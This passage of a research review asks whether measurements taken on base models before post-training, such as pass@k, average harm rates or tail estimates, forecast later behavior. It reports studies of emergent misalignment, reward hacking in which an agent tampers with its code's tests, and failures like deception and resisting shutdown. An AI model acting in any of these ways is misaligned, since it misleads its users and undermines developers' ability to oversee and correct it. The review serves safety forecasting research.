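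Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it too, and Bansal and colleagues suggest using the earlier score as a forecast that takes little compute. However, they give no correlation and don't test whether pass@k is a better predictor than pass@1. Later checkpoints are better in many ways, so almost any measure of pretraining progress would show the same trend.

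For some checkpoints pretrained on four to ten billion tokens, reinforcement learning worked with some random seeds and failed with others. Runs from the same checkpoint start with the same pass@k, so no measurement of the checkpoint could have predicted which seeds would fail. The main results show the runs that worked.

The starting score was also a poor guide to how much a model would improve. On harder competition problems, a base model with four billion parameters scored higher than the smaller one both before and after reinforcement learning, but it didn't improve by more. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in math and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining did lead to larger gains.

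### Forecasts for individual prompts

A forecast of the riskiest prompts has to be accurate for individual prompts. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides a prompt-level test for factual recall. Its "base" models are instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model had to answer factual questions directly, without reasoning first, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. The test questions covered none of the facts in the training questions.

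Before this training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to every test question. They then took the questions the model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding and checked how many it got right after training. The results below are for Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries.

| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Questions answered correctly after training |
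|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The frequency of correct answers before training is therefore quite informative about which questions the model will get right afterward, even though it never trained on them. By the 3/n rule, a count of zero is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, so the top row probably includes both facts the model nearly recalls and facts it doesn't know.

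Questions with a count of zero were also the most useful to train on. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. Training on an equally large set of questions that the models already answered correctly at least half the time produced 31%. Repeated sampling during training occasionally turned up a correct answer, and the reward then made such answers more common. However, reinforcement learning brought no clear improvement on SimpleQA, a harder benchmark where the models began with 4% to 5% correct.

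Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, examined the same boundary in a small artificial task. The model must apply two to four operations to a five-digit string. Each operation either rotates the digits or adds three to the first digit. Qu fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of single operations and combinations, which gave 18 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, Qu drew 64 samples on each of 150 held-out problems and then ran the same reinforcement learning with three random seeds.

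Nine checkpoints solved at least one problem before reinforcement learning, and all nine improved. The other nine solved none, and eight of them stayed at zero. Three of these could perform each operation almost perfectly on its own but never combined them correctly, and two of the three didn't improve. Being able to perform each operation was therefore not enough when the model never produced a complete solution that training could reward.

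The exception was a version of Gemma-3-1B, which went from no successes to an average pass@1 of 48% after 150 training updates. Qu later checked the training problems and found that, before training, the model had solved six out of 2,000 at least once in 64 samples. If it solved each of the six exactly once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 samples. At that rate, the test of 150 problems had a 64% chance of finding no successes before training.

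Qu's results provide little evidence on whether pass@64 forecasts better than pass@1, because the two measures rank each model's checkpoints in almost the same order. The order differs for only one pair, from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The checkpoint with the higher pass@64 (9.3% against 7.3%) but the lower pass@1 (0.5% against 4.6%) had the higher pass@1 after training (40% against 31%). That favors pass@64, but it is a single pair in an artificial task.

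### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

How well a measurement before training predicts the result also depends on whether training only amplifies existing behavior. Yue and colleagues began the current dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* By Qu's account, they found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but that the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. On this view, the base models could already produce the successful solutions, and training made those solutions more likely.

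The results on recall of facts mostly fit this view. Yang and colleagues found that one or two attempts after training did as well as 16 or 32 before it, and that the gap narrowed substantially by 256 attempts.

Bansal and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the earlier training. It raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32 when it followed supervised fine-tuning, but raised both when they applied it directly to a pretraining checkpoint. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, which left the model less to discover during reinforcement learning.

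Reinforcement learning may add more new abilities on tasks that require tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as a question about the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts per question, the model solved 77 questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. Its pass@1 fell from 36% to 34%, so the improvement appeared only with many attempts.

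The gain is too small to be conclusive. If training had made no difference and each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. On math problems without tools, the same comparison gave three gains and three losses. There is stronger evidence of a difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems. Of the ten questions that only one of the two models solved, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly shifted probability among strategies that the assistant already had.

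Much of this disagreement is about how many attempts are enough. Too few can miss a rare ability, but with many attempts a model can succeed by guessing. If a problem has 100 possible answers, 256 random guesses will include the right one 92% of the time. In practice, forecasting depends on whether a behavior was frequent enough before training for the available test to find it, and the Gemma result shows that it may not have been.

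### Rewarded successes and penalized harm

In all these reinforcement learning experiments, the reward favored the behavior that researchers had measured beforehand. Safety training usually penalizes harmful behavior, so it divides the odds of that behavior by a large factor instead of multiplying them. The results therefore apply most directly to harm that the reward favors by mistake. If raters prefer flattering answers, or an agent can get full marks by tampering with the tests for its code, training could make a base model's rare flattery or tampering more common, as it did with rare correct solutions. Finding no such behavior in 64 samples per prompt would then be weak evidence that it will stay rare after training.

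When training penalizes harm, the relevant rare success is a harmless reply to one of the prompts most likely to elicit harm from the base model. But if developers first use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model harmless replies to these prompts, how often the base model gave them may matter much less.

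## Evidence on harmful behavior: what measurements before training have predicted

Harmful behavior is harder to forecast than math scores, partly because successful safety training leaves so little of it to measure. Two models might solve 30% and 50% of a set of math problems after reinforcement learning, but testers may find no harmful output from either one after safety training. Researchers then can't use the test results to check a forecast of which model would be more harmful.

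### The floor problem

Suppose the true harm rates of many finished models are spread evenly between zero and 2 in 10,000, and some measurement on their base models predicts these rates perfectly. A researcher testing the forecast has to estimate each finished model's rate from a limited number of responses. The table shows how good the perfect forecast would appear on average.

| Responses per finished model | Apparent correlation |
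|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.88 |

If each model gives 1,000 responses, about 91% of the models produce no harmful output, and most of the others produce one, largely by luck. With only ten models, there is a 37% chance that none of them produces a harmful output, which leaves the correlation undefined. The differences between the models still matter, because a rate of 2 in 10,000 means 200 harmful outputs in a million responses.

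The same problem arises when comparing prompts instead of models. Zhang and colleagues published harmlessness scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the assistant made from it. They tested both on eight questions in three formats each. Over these 24 versions, the base model averaged 91.2 and the assistant 99.7. The base model's scores ranged from 67 to nearly 100, while 18 of the assistant's were above 99.9.

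These figures are a small test of whether a base model's riskiest prompts stay the riskiest after post-training. The base model's two lowest scores, 67 and 68, were on two versions of a question from someone who has had enough of their husband, and the assistant scored above 99 on both. The assistant's lowest score, 97.1, was on a question about making a quick buck, which had the base model's fifth-lowest score. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.3, but with so few questions the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Differences of one or two points near the top of the scale could also come from how the judge scores answers.

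In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model already trained as an assistant, on 1,000 ordinary conversations and on two versions of this dataset with about a quarter of the conversations removed. In every case, the average increase in misaligned answers was 0.0002 or less, too small for the test to show whether removing conversations had helped.

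Part of this floor comes from how they built the test. They discarded any multiple-choice question on which at least one of three recent assistants chose the misaligned answer more than 20% of the time. This removes ambiguous questions, but also questions on which good assistants really do misbehave, which would matter most for a tail estimate.

Importance sampling on the post-trained model could measure harmful outcomes that are too rare for ordinary sampling to detect. Most researchers have instead studied training that makes an assistant more harmful, which produces enough harmful outputs to count.

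### Training that makes an assistant worse

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that an assistant they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to general questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, show that fine-tuning a model on harmful advice about one subject can often make it give misaligned answers about others. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant model they call "Base", one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports advice. They then sampled eight answers to each of 168 questions outside these subjects. A judge rated 26.8% of the answers as both misaligned and coherent after medical training, 34.5% after financial and 27.3% after sports. A copy trained on harmless medical advice gave no such answers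 in a separate test of 112 responses.

The copies all started from the same model, so no measurement of that model could have distinguished the harmless training from the harmful training. But the starting model may influence how the misalignment arises. In each harmful copy, Haseeb and Tahir ranked the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) by how strongly they pushed the model's activations toward misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. When the researchers replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original assistant, the rate of misaligned answers on nine questions fell from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, from 51% to 13% for the financial copy, and from 42% to 11% for the sports copy. They identified these heads by examining the copies after training, so the result is not a forecast.

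### Which questions go wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a base model's answers to a question predict the answers of an assistant after narrow harmful training. Between the two measurements, the developer post-trained the base model into an assistant, and Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the assistant on a narrow dataset. Their datasets included insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. This comparison used only Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters.

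They sampled 50 or 100 answers per question from both models. For each fine-tuned model, they then correlated the questions' average harmlessness scores before and after the two stages. They did the same for the spread (the standard deviation of a question's scores). The table gives the average correlations.

| Questions | Fine-tuned models | Correlation of averages | Correlation of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
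| 24 general questions from earlier work | 16 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark | 7 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 1,414 common user questions | 5 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.3 means that the base model's average score accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions in the fine-tuned model's average score. Sampling error is only a small part of why the correlation is weak. With 50 answers per question, the fine-tuned model's average is typically off by four or five points, while the averages differed between questions by about 25 points.

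The relation also depends heavily on the training data. Only three of the five models had correlations significant at the 1% level, which with 1,414 questions requires a correlation of only about 0.07. If the other two were below 0.07, these three must have averaged at least 0.45 to bring the overall average to 0.30. For the assistant trained on insecure code, the published scores on the 24 general questions give a correlation of about −0.1. Its worst score was 74, on a version of the quick-buck question where the base model had scored 96.

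Even the stronger correlations might mostly reflect differences between the questions rather than anything particular to the base model. Almost any model probably gives worse answers to a question about revenge than to one about cooking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work test whether this base model's scores contain anything more specific by comparing them with scores from an unrelated base model.

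### Why the spread is not a tail estimate

The correlations of spreads don't test whether rare bad answers before training predict rare bad answers afterward, because two questions can have the same spread and very different tails. If half the answers to one question score 60 and the other half score 100, the spread is 20, but no answer scores below 60. If 4% of the answers to another question score 0, the most harmful score possible, and the rest score 100, the spread is also about 20.

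The average also limits the spread, because scores can't exceed 100. With an average of 99.9, the spread can be at most about 3. If a question's average stays near 100 after training, its spread must stay small, so the correlation of spreads partly reflects the correlation of averages. The published spreads may also contain errors. One question has an average of 99.95 and a spread of 5.24, more than twice the maximum possible on this scale.

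A test of tail prediction would compare the share of very low scores before and after training. Fifty or 100 answers per question would be enough for answers that occur several percent of the time, but not for much rarer ones.

### What activations before training add

Zhang and colleagues got better predictions from activations than from the base model's answers. They did this separately for the base model and for the assistant before harmful training:

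1. Run the model on each question, without generating an answer, and record the activations in the last layer.
2. Measure how strongly they point along each of 150 random directions, and square the results.
3. Fit a Lasso regression, which gives most of the 150 numbers a weight of zero, to predict the question's harmlessness score after the harmful training.
4. Test the regression on questions left out of the fit.

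The regressions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the training data, the questions and how the activations were combined. With the base model's activations, they explained 27% to 48%. Guessing the average score for every question gave a typical error of 24 to 27 points, compared with 16 to 21 points for the regressions.

The activations come from before the harmful training, but the regression is fitted to scores measured after it. A developer therefore can't use it to predict what the training will do, because they would first have to train the model and test it on several hundred questions. The regression could then help find risky questions in a larger set, much as extreme-value extrapolation uses a small test set to forecast results on a larger one.

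When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores between questions 200 times, the regressions never did as well as they had with the real scores, so chance doesn't explain the result. But the activations might only identify each question's subject. If training on bad medical advice makes a model answer medical questions badly, a regression could learn this from any representation that separates medical questions from others, including one from a different model.

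The regressions also predict average scores. A method accurate to within 16 points on average may still predict poorly on the few worst questions, because the regression gives them no special weight.

### Forecasting from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* examines whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure more common. Chen and colleagues used 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, resisting shutdown and complying with harmful requests. Most of the models were already assistants, so "base model" in this paper means a model before the further fine-tuning.

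For each kind of failure, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each, and sampled 20 answers per question before and after fine-tuning. They counted a failure as having emerged if the increase in the rate of misaligned answers was statistically significant and larger than the change harmless fine-tuning usually causes in that model.

Their best forecaster combines four numbers, all available before the fine-tuning:

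- **Failure frequency:** how often this kind of failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs with other models and datasets.
- **Targeted push:** how consistently the dataset pushes a model toward this failure, as scored by language models that read the data.
- **Broad push:** the highest of the dataset's targeted scores across all 16 failures.
- **Prior rate:** how often the model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

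A logistic regression turns these into a probability. Chen and colleagues tested it on 426 cases, each a combination of a model, a dataset and a kind of failure. The cases came from the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which they had used to fit the regression. The failure emerged in 95 cases. The regression's AUROC was 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. They also asked 17 language models directly for a forecast, and the best reached 0.653.

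The prior rate contributed little. With all four inputs scaled to the same spread, the weight was +2.40 for the broad push, +0.96 for failure frequency and −0.19 for the prior rate. The prior rate's weight is no longer clearly different from zero after accounting for cases that share a dataset (p = 0.086). Used alone, with higher rates treated as riskier, the prior rate had an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than chance.

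Chen and colleagues attribute the negative sign largely to the way they measured the outcome, which is the increase in a model's rate of misaligned answers and is calculated by subtracting the prior rate. If a dataset brought every model to a rate of 10%, a model that started at 1% would rise by nine points and one that started at 8% by two. The failure would be more likely to count as having emerged in the first model, though both would end up equally harmful. The negative sign therefore doesn't mean that a high prior rate makes a model safer.

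Comparing cases within a single kind of failure or within a single dataset shows what each input contributes:

| Inputs | All cases | Within one kind of failure | Within one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure frequency | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Failure frequency and prior rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

(The last row is slightly below 0.801 because Chen and colleagues fitted these versions to less data.)

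Failure frequency is the same for every case within one kind of failure, so the 0.700 in the second row must come from the prior rate alone. The effect is sizable but negative, with lower prior rates counted as riskier. It also reflects differences between just five models, since a model's prior rate is the same for every dataset. Most of the rest comes from reading the training data. But within one dataset, reading the data adds nothing to the other inputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that their forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model.

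A tail estimate might still be informative despite these results. The prior rate is an average over 200 questions and was only about 3% for these models, so a few questions with high rates could have produced most of it. Chen and colleagues did not use the rates on the riskiest questions as a separate input and forecast only whether the average would rise.

The outcome may also differ from behavior in conversation. An automated auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 before and after it was fine-tuned on ordinary chat data. A judge rated how concerning the behavior was on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 2.82 to 2.95. This difference was too small to distinguish from zero once the analysis accounted for similar results within each kind of failure.

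Most developers don't fine-tune on deliberately bad examples. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety. They scored these models and the models they were fine-tuned from on 1,523 safety prompts, then used the scores to train small add-ons that make a fine-tuned model describe how its safety has changed. This method works only after fine-tuning, but the same kind of data could show whether a starting model's scores predict changes from ordinary fine-tuning.

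### Whether differences between base models survive post-training

Tice and colleagues come closest to testing whether base-model averages predict a finished assistant's behavior, because they gave several base models the same post-training. The four main models had the same size and design but differed in how their pretraining data portrayed AI. The developers pretrained each version only once, so some of the differences between them could come from chance in training.

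All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, followed by direct preference optimization on 270,000 pairs of responses. Before this training, on questions drawn from articles, the base model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained with extra documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Afterward, with a system prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, about 70% of its original size.

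For this pair, the base model's average correctly predicted which assistant would be safer, but for another pair it did not. A base model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI had the highest rate of choosing the misaligned action, 51%. After post-training, it chose that action less often than the model trained on ordinary data, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

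The factor R in the odds formula for idealized reinforcement learning differed across the three models. Between the base-model test and the assistant test with the system prompt, the odds of a misaligned choice fell by about 37% for the model trained on ordinary data and by more than half for the model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI. They stayed about the same for the model trained with extra documents about well-behaved AI. The formula doesn't strictly apply to this kind of training, and the system prompt accounts for part of the change. But a forecast that assumed the same proportional change in odds for every base model would have ranked two of these assistants in the wrong order.

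Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in a final stretch of base training reduced the base model's rate of misaligned choices more than spreading them throughout training. After post-training, the order reversed, and the assistant with the late documents had a rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the one that had seen them throughout. This difference is small enough to be chance, but the result does not support choosing between base models based on a small gap in their average rates.

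The results partly avoid a floor effect because the post-training didn't target the behavior in the test. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests from users, whereas the test concerned deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. Safety training aimed at these behaviors might have brought all four models' rates close to zero and hidden any remaining differences between them, or it might have removed the differences.

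Tice and colleagues also tested whether pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI protects a model from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow harmful training, and found that it didn't. So the base model's rate of misaligned choices helped predict its behavior after ordinary post-training but not after narrow harmful training.

They report averages, as do Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, so their results don't show whether the riskiest questions for a base model remain the riskiest after post-training. They also don't show whether the base models' tails would have predicted that the model with the highest average wouldn't become the worst assistant.

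### Reward hacking before and after training

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting the way its work is graded instead of doing the task as intended. In one question Chen and colleagues used, a student says they will judge the assistant's advice on a research paper by the number of relevant references. The misaligned answer is to add as many references as possible, relevant or not.

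Researchers measured the rates of reward hacking and other failures before and after fine-tuning on 1,000 tutoring examples in which the assistant satisfies a grading rule in a way that makes the work itself worse. In GPT-4.1, this training increased several failures, and reward hacking increased the most. Every example demonstrated reward hacking, so the model could learn it even if it had almost never done it before.

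Reinforcement learning can reward a hack only if the model produces it, so how often the model does so before training should matter more. Suppose an agent tampers with the tests for its code once in 50,000 attempts. If the risk is the same on every task, an evaluation with 64 attempts on each of 150 tasks has an 83% chance of including no tampering. A training run with 250,000 attempts would include about five cases, and the reward would favor the tampering each time.

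The studies of emergent misalignment and alignment pretraining can't show how often reinforcement learning makes a rewarded hack more common, because they used supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization. Aranguri and McGrath found that compliance with one harmful request became far more common during reinforcement learning. But the reward was unrelated to the request, so the increase was a side effect of training, not a hack that the reward had selected. Measuring a hack properly would require counting it on the same tasks before and after training, with enough attempts beforehand to detect a behavior that the training run will probably encounter.

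## Comparing tail estimates and averages as predictors

Researchers could test tail estimates by giving different base models the same post-training, as Tice and colleagues did, but they would need many more models than the four in that study. They would also have to account for measurement noise, which is usually larger for a tail estimate than for an average and can make the better predictor look worse.

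### A fair test

The test could have four steps (the numbers are examples):

1. Collect base models of the same size that differ in their pretraining data. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used models of up to about one billion parameters trained on 25 different collections of text, which might be a starting point.
2. Sample 100 responses from each base model to each of the same 1,000 requests. The average predictor is the mean prompt risk. The tail predictor is the worst-prompt risk forecast for 10,000 requests from a line through the ten highest scores.
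3. Give all the base models the same post-training.
4. Estimate each assistant's worst-prompt risk on 10,000 fresh requests from the same source. This is the outcome that both predictors have to forecast.

Step 4 has to use new requests because a base model and its assistant might both fail on the same request. Reusing that request would make the tail estimate look predictive without showing that it can forecast failures on untested requests.

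Using the same responses for both predictors puts the average at a disadvantage. Suppose the risk per request has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 100 responses to each of 1,000 requests, the average has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Sampling one response to each of 100,000 different requests requires the same total number of responses but reduces the standard error to 0.03 points. A second comparison should therefore keep that total fixed and distribute the responses across requests in the way that best suits each predictor.

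Researchers should choose the tail predictor before they see the outcomes, because if they try ten versions, one could easily do well by chance. The known bias of the fitted line matters less for this comparison, because an error that is the same for every model doesn't change the models' ranking.

The test can show which predictor ranks the assistants better on its own, which matters to a developer who can measure only one. It can also show whether the tail estimate improves a forecast that already uses the average. A tail estimate could do worse alone and still contain information that the average lacks.

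### How noise can reverse the ranking

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation between models that comes from real differences and not from noise. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, discuss the standard correction for noise, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. It rests on this relation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of outcome)

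Suppose that the outcome has a reliability of 0.7 and the two predictors have these invented values:

| Predictor | True correlation with outcome | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail estimate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Average rate | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

The tail is more closely related to the outcome than the average is, but the average appears to be the better predictor. Only a difference in the two predictors' reliabilities can cause this reversal, because noise in the outcome multiplies both correlations by 0.84.

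More sampling can restore the tail estimate's advantage. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a measurement has reliability ρ, the mean of K independent repetitions has reliability Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). With four repetitions, reliability rises to 0.73 for the tail and 0.97 for the average, and the observed correlations become 0.57 and 0.50, respectively.

A developer with a fixed budget will always have noisy measurements, so the observed correlations are the relevant ones. In the example, they make the average the better choice. The true correlations matter more to a researcher deciding whether to develop better tail estimators.

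Either way, the comparison needs many base models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* correlated an activation measure with compliance across 14 models at different stages of training. The correlation was −0.55, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.83 to −0.02, and the rank correlation of −0.42 was not significant. If the two predictors in the example have a true correlation of 0.75 with each other, a test would need over 2,000 base models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between correlations of 0.42 and 0.48. With no measurement noise, it would need about 40 to detect the difference between 0.8 and 0.6.

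### Estimating reliability from split prompt sets

To estimate a predictor's reliability, one can split the requests at random into two halves, keeping all rewordings of a request in the same half, then compute the predictor on each half for every base model and correlate the two sets of results across models. If that correlation is r, the predictor's reliability on the full set is about 2r/(1 + r). Correlations of 0.25 for the tail estimate and 0.82 for the average would give the reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 in the example.

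The result depends on the split, so averaging over many splits is better. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 1,000 random splits of its human respondents. It notes that the formulas are only approximate for rank correlations.

Unreliable measurements make correlations look weaker, so a weak correlation is easier to interpret when reliability is known. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured which questions a model answers differently when irrelevant text precedes them, and found almost no correlation between models. On one benchmark, reliability was at least 0.75 for every model, so a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22. Noise alone therefore couldn't explain the result.

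The split-half formula suits averages better than tail estimates, because an average over 1,000 requests is the mean of the averages over its two halves. A line through the ten highest scores of 1,000 isn't the mean of the two lines through the ten highest scores in each half. For the tail estimate, repeating the whole measurement on a second set of 1,000 requests would be safer. The correlation between the two full measurements estimates the reliability directly, but this takes twice as many requests.

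Splitting the requests also doesn't account for noise from training. Heineman and colleagues found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on a science benchmark varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints. Averaging over several late checkpoints made small models better predictors of large ones. Harm rates might vary similarly, and tail estimates could vary more.

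High reliability doesn't make a measurement a good predictor. If a judge mistakes quotations for harm, it will do so in both halves of the data, and the error will look like a real difference between models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports split-half reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.995 for models' descriptions of themselves, even though those descriptions didn't match the models' behavior.

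Once the reliabilities are known, the true correlation can be estimated by dividing the observed one by the square root of their product. This is risky with few models. If 25 base models give a reliability of 0.4, its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.69. A reliability estimate of 0.1 would turn the observed correlation of 0.42 into an impossible 1.6. Li and Ni applied the correction to two measures of how hard images are to classify and got correlations with absolute values above 1 for 70 of 100 classes. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using their upper confidence limits in place of the estimates. With 25 base models, that rule might often leave the tail estimate's correlation uncorrected.

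### Whether the tail adds anything to the average

The usual way to answer the second question is to put both predictors into a regression and check whether the tail estimate still helps predict the outcome. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how noise can make this test misleading. In its example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which vanished after controlling for the recorded temperature. A correlation of 0.33 remained after controlling instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4. Ice cream sales seemed to help predict deaths only because the ratings were a poor measure of heat.

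The same thing could happen with the average and the tail. Suppose the outcome depends only on the tail, and the average predicts it only because the two predictors have a true correlation of 0.75. The average's true correlation with the outcome is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as in the table. The partial correlation measures how closely a predictor follows the outcome when the other predictor is held fixed:

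| Predictor | Partial correlation without noise | With the reliabilities above |
|---|---|---|
| Tail estimate | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Average rate | 0 | 0.35 |

In the regression, the average would appear to contribute more than the tail, even though it contributes nothing of its own. If the outcome instead depended only on the average, noise in the average could make the tail seem useful, but the effect would be smaller because the average is more reliable.

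A larger sample makes this error more likely because the test has more power to detect the spurious contribution. For a nominal false-positive rate of 5% and reliabilities of 0.4, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate an actual false-positive rate of 12% with 30 observations and strong correlations, and 76% with 30,000 observations and weak ones. They recommend structural equation models, which explicitly model measurement noise. With a few dozen base models, it may be simpler to measure the average precisely enough that little noise remains.

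If the aim is only to forecast better, researchers can fit one forecast with the average alone and another with both the average and the tail estimate, then compare their errors on base models left out of the fit. Kang and colleagues tested combined forecasts of math scores this way, fitting on half of their fine-tuned assistants and predicting the rest. For Llama, averaging the forecasts from pass@64 and held-out loss explained 94% of the variation, compared with 87% for pass@64 alone and 88% for held-out loss alone. For Mistral, the combination explained 72%, less than the 79% for held-out loss alone. Even an improvement wouldn't prove that the predictors measure different things, because combining two noisy measurements of the same quantity also reduces noise.

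### When an average is enough

An average rate can be estimated from relatively few responses and varies little between samples, because every response contributes to it. If the distribution of risk across prompts has the same shape in every base model, the average determines the whole distribution. Whatever the post-training does, the average is then enough for prediction, and a tail estimate is a noisier measurement of the same thing.

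Suppose the natural logarithm of prompt risk is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and all the risks are far below 1. The risk level exceeded by one prompt in 10,000 is then exp(3.72σ − σ²/2) times the average. This factor is 25 if σ is 1 and 230 if σ is 2. If all base models have the same σ, ranking them by average also ranks them by tail. If σ differs, the rankings can differ too. For example, a model with σ = 1 and five times the average risk of a model with σ = 2 would still have the lower tail risk. Comparing σ across base models, after allowing for sampling noise, would therefore be a useful check before putting effort into tail estimates.

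The evidence that tail shapes differ comes mostly from finished models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but with more in large ones. Tail shape also depends on the prompting method. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another with one attempt per request but more successful with 15. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that, for a fixed source of prompts and a fixed risk score, the tail's shape is a property of the model and can change with training.

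Tail estimates also have an advantage where averages have a floor problem. An average's reliability depends on how much the models' true rates differ. With a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, reliability is about 0.9 if the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across models, but only 0.26 if the standard deviation is 0.1 points. Tail estimates can have a ceiling problem instead, if every base model has some prompt with a risk close to 1.

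### Zeros, scales and costs

Prompt risks can range from one in a million to nearly 1. On an ordinary scale, a few high-risk models would dominate the correlation. A logarithmic scale spreads out the low risks but squeezes 0.99 and 0.9999 together, even though the difference between them can matter after safety training. The log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), spread out both low and high risks.

An estimate of zero has no finite logarithm or log odds. Replacing zero with a small constant makes the result depend on the constant. If two models have estimates of 0 and 10^−4, replacing the zero with 10^−6 puts the first model two orders of magnitude below the second, while 10^−12 puts it eight below. Rank correlation avoids the choice but treats all zeros as ties. Fitting a statistical model to the counts is better because it treats zero harmful responses in 100 as weaker evidence of safety than zero in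 100,000.

Correlations also don't reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose five of 100 assistants are dangerous. A forecast from averages selects 10 assistants for extra testing and misses two of the dangerous ones, while a forecast from tails selects 40 and misses none. If the penalty is 1 for each assistant tested and 50 for each dangerous one missed, the total is 110 for the averages and 40 for the tails. If the penalty for a miss is 5, the totals are 20 and 40. Parulekar and Liu found a similar reversal between estimators when they changed the penalty for underestimates in their Shifted-Power Bregman loss. Researchers should therefore set the penalties before comparing the predictors.

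### Results that would favor each side

The case for tail estimates would be strong if they ranked the assistants better than averages did and if adding them to a precisely measured average reduced the prediction error on new base models. If they ranked the assistants worse than averages did but still reduced the error when added, they would be worth using only alongside the average.

Average rates would be the better choice if adding a reliable tail estimate to them did not improve predictions, and developers could then reasonably save the expense of tail estimation. The estimate must be reliable because one with a reliability of 0.4 might fail to improve predictions through noise alone.

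Researchers would have to train each base model on several datasets to find out whether the post-training data matter more than either predictor. Suppose the choice of dataset explains 70% of the variation in the outcome, and the choice of base model explains 15%. Across all the assistants, no measure of the base models could then have a correlation with the outcome above √0.15, or about 0.39. The data would also matter more if the ranking of the base models changed from one dataset to another, because no single score per base model could predict all those rankings.

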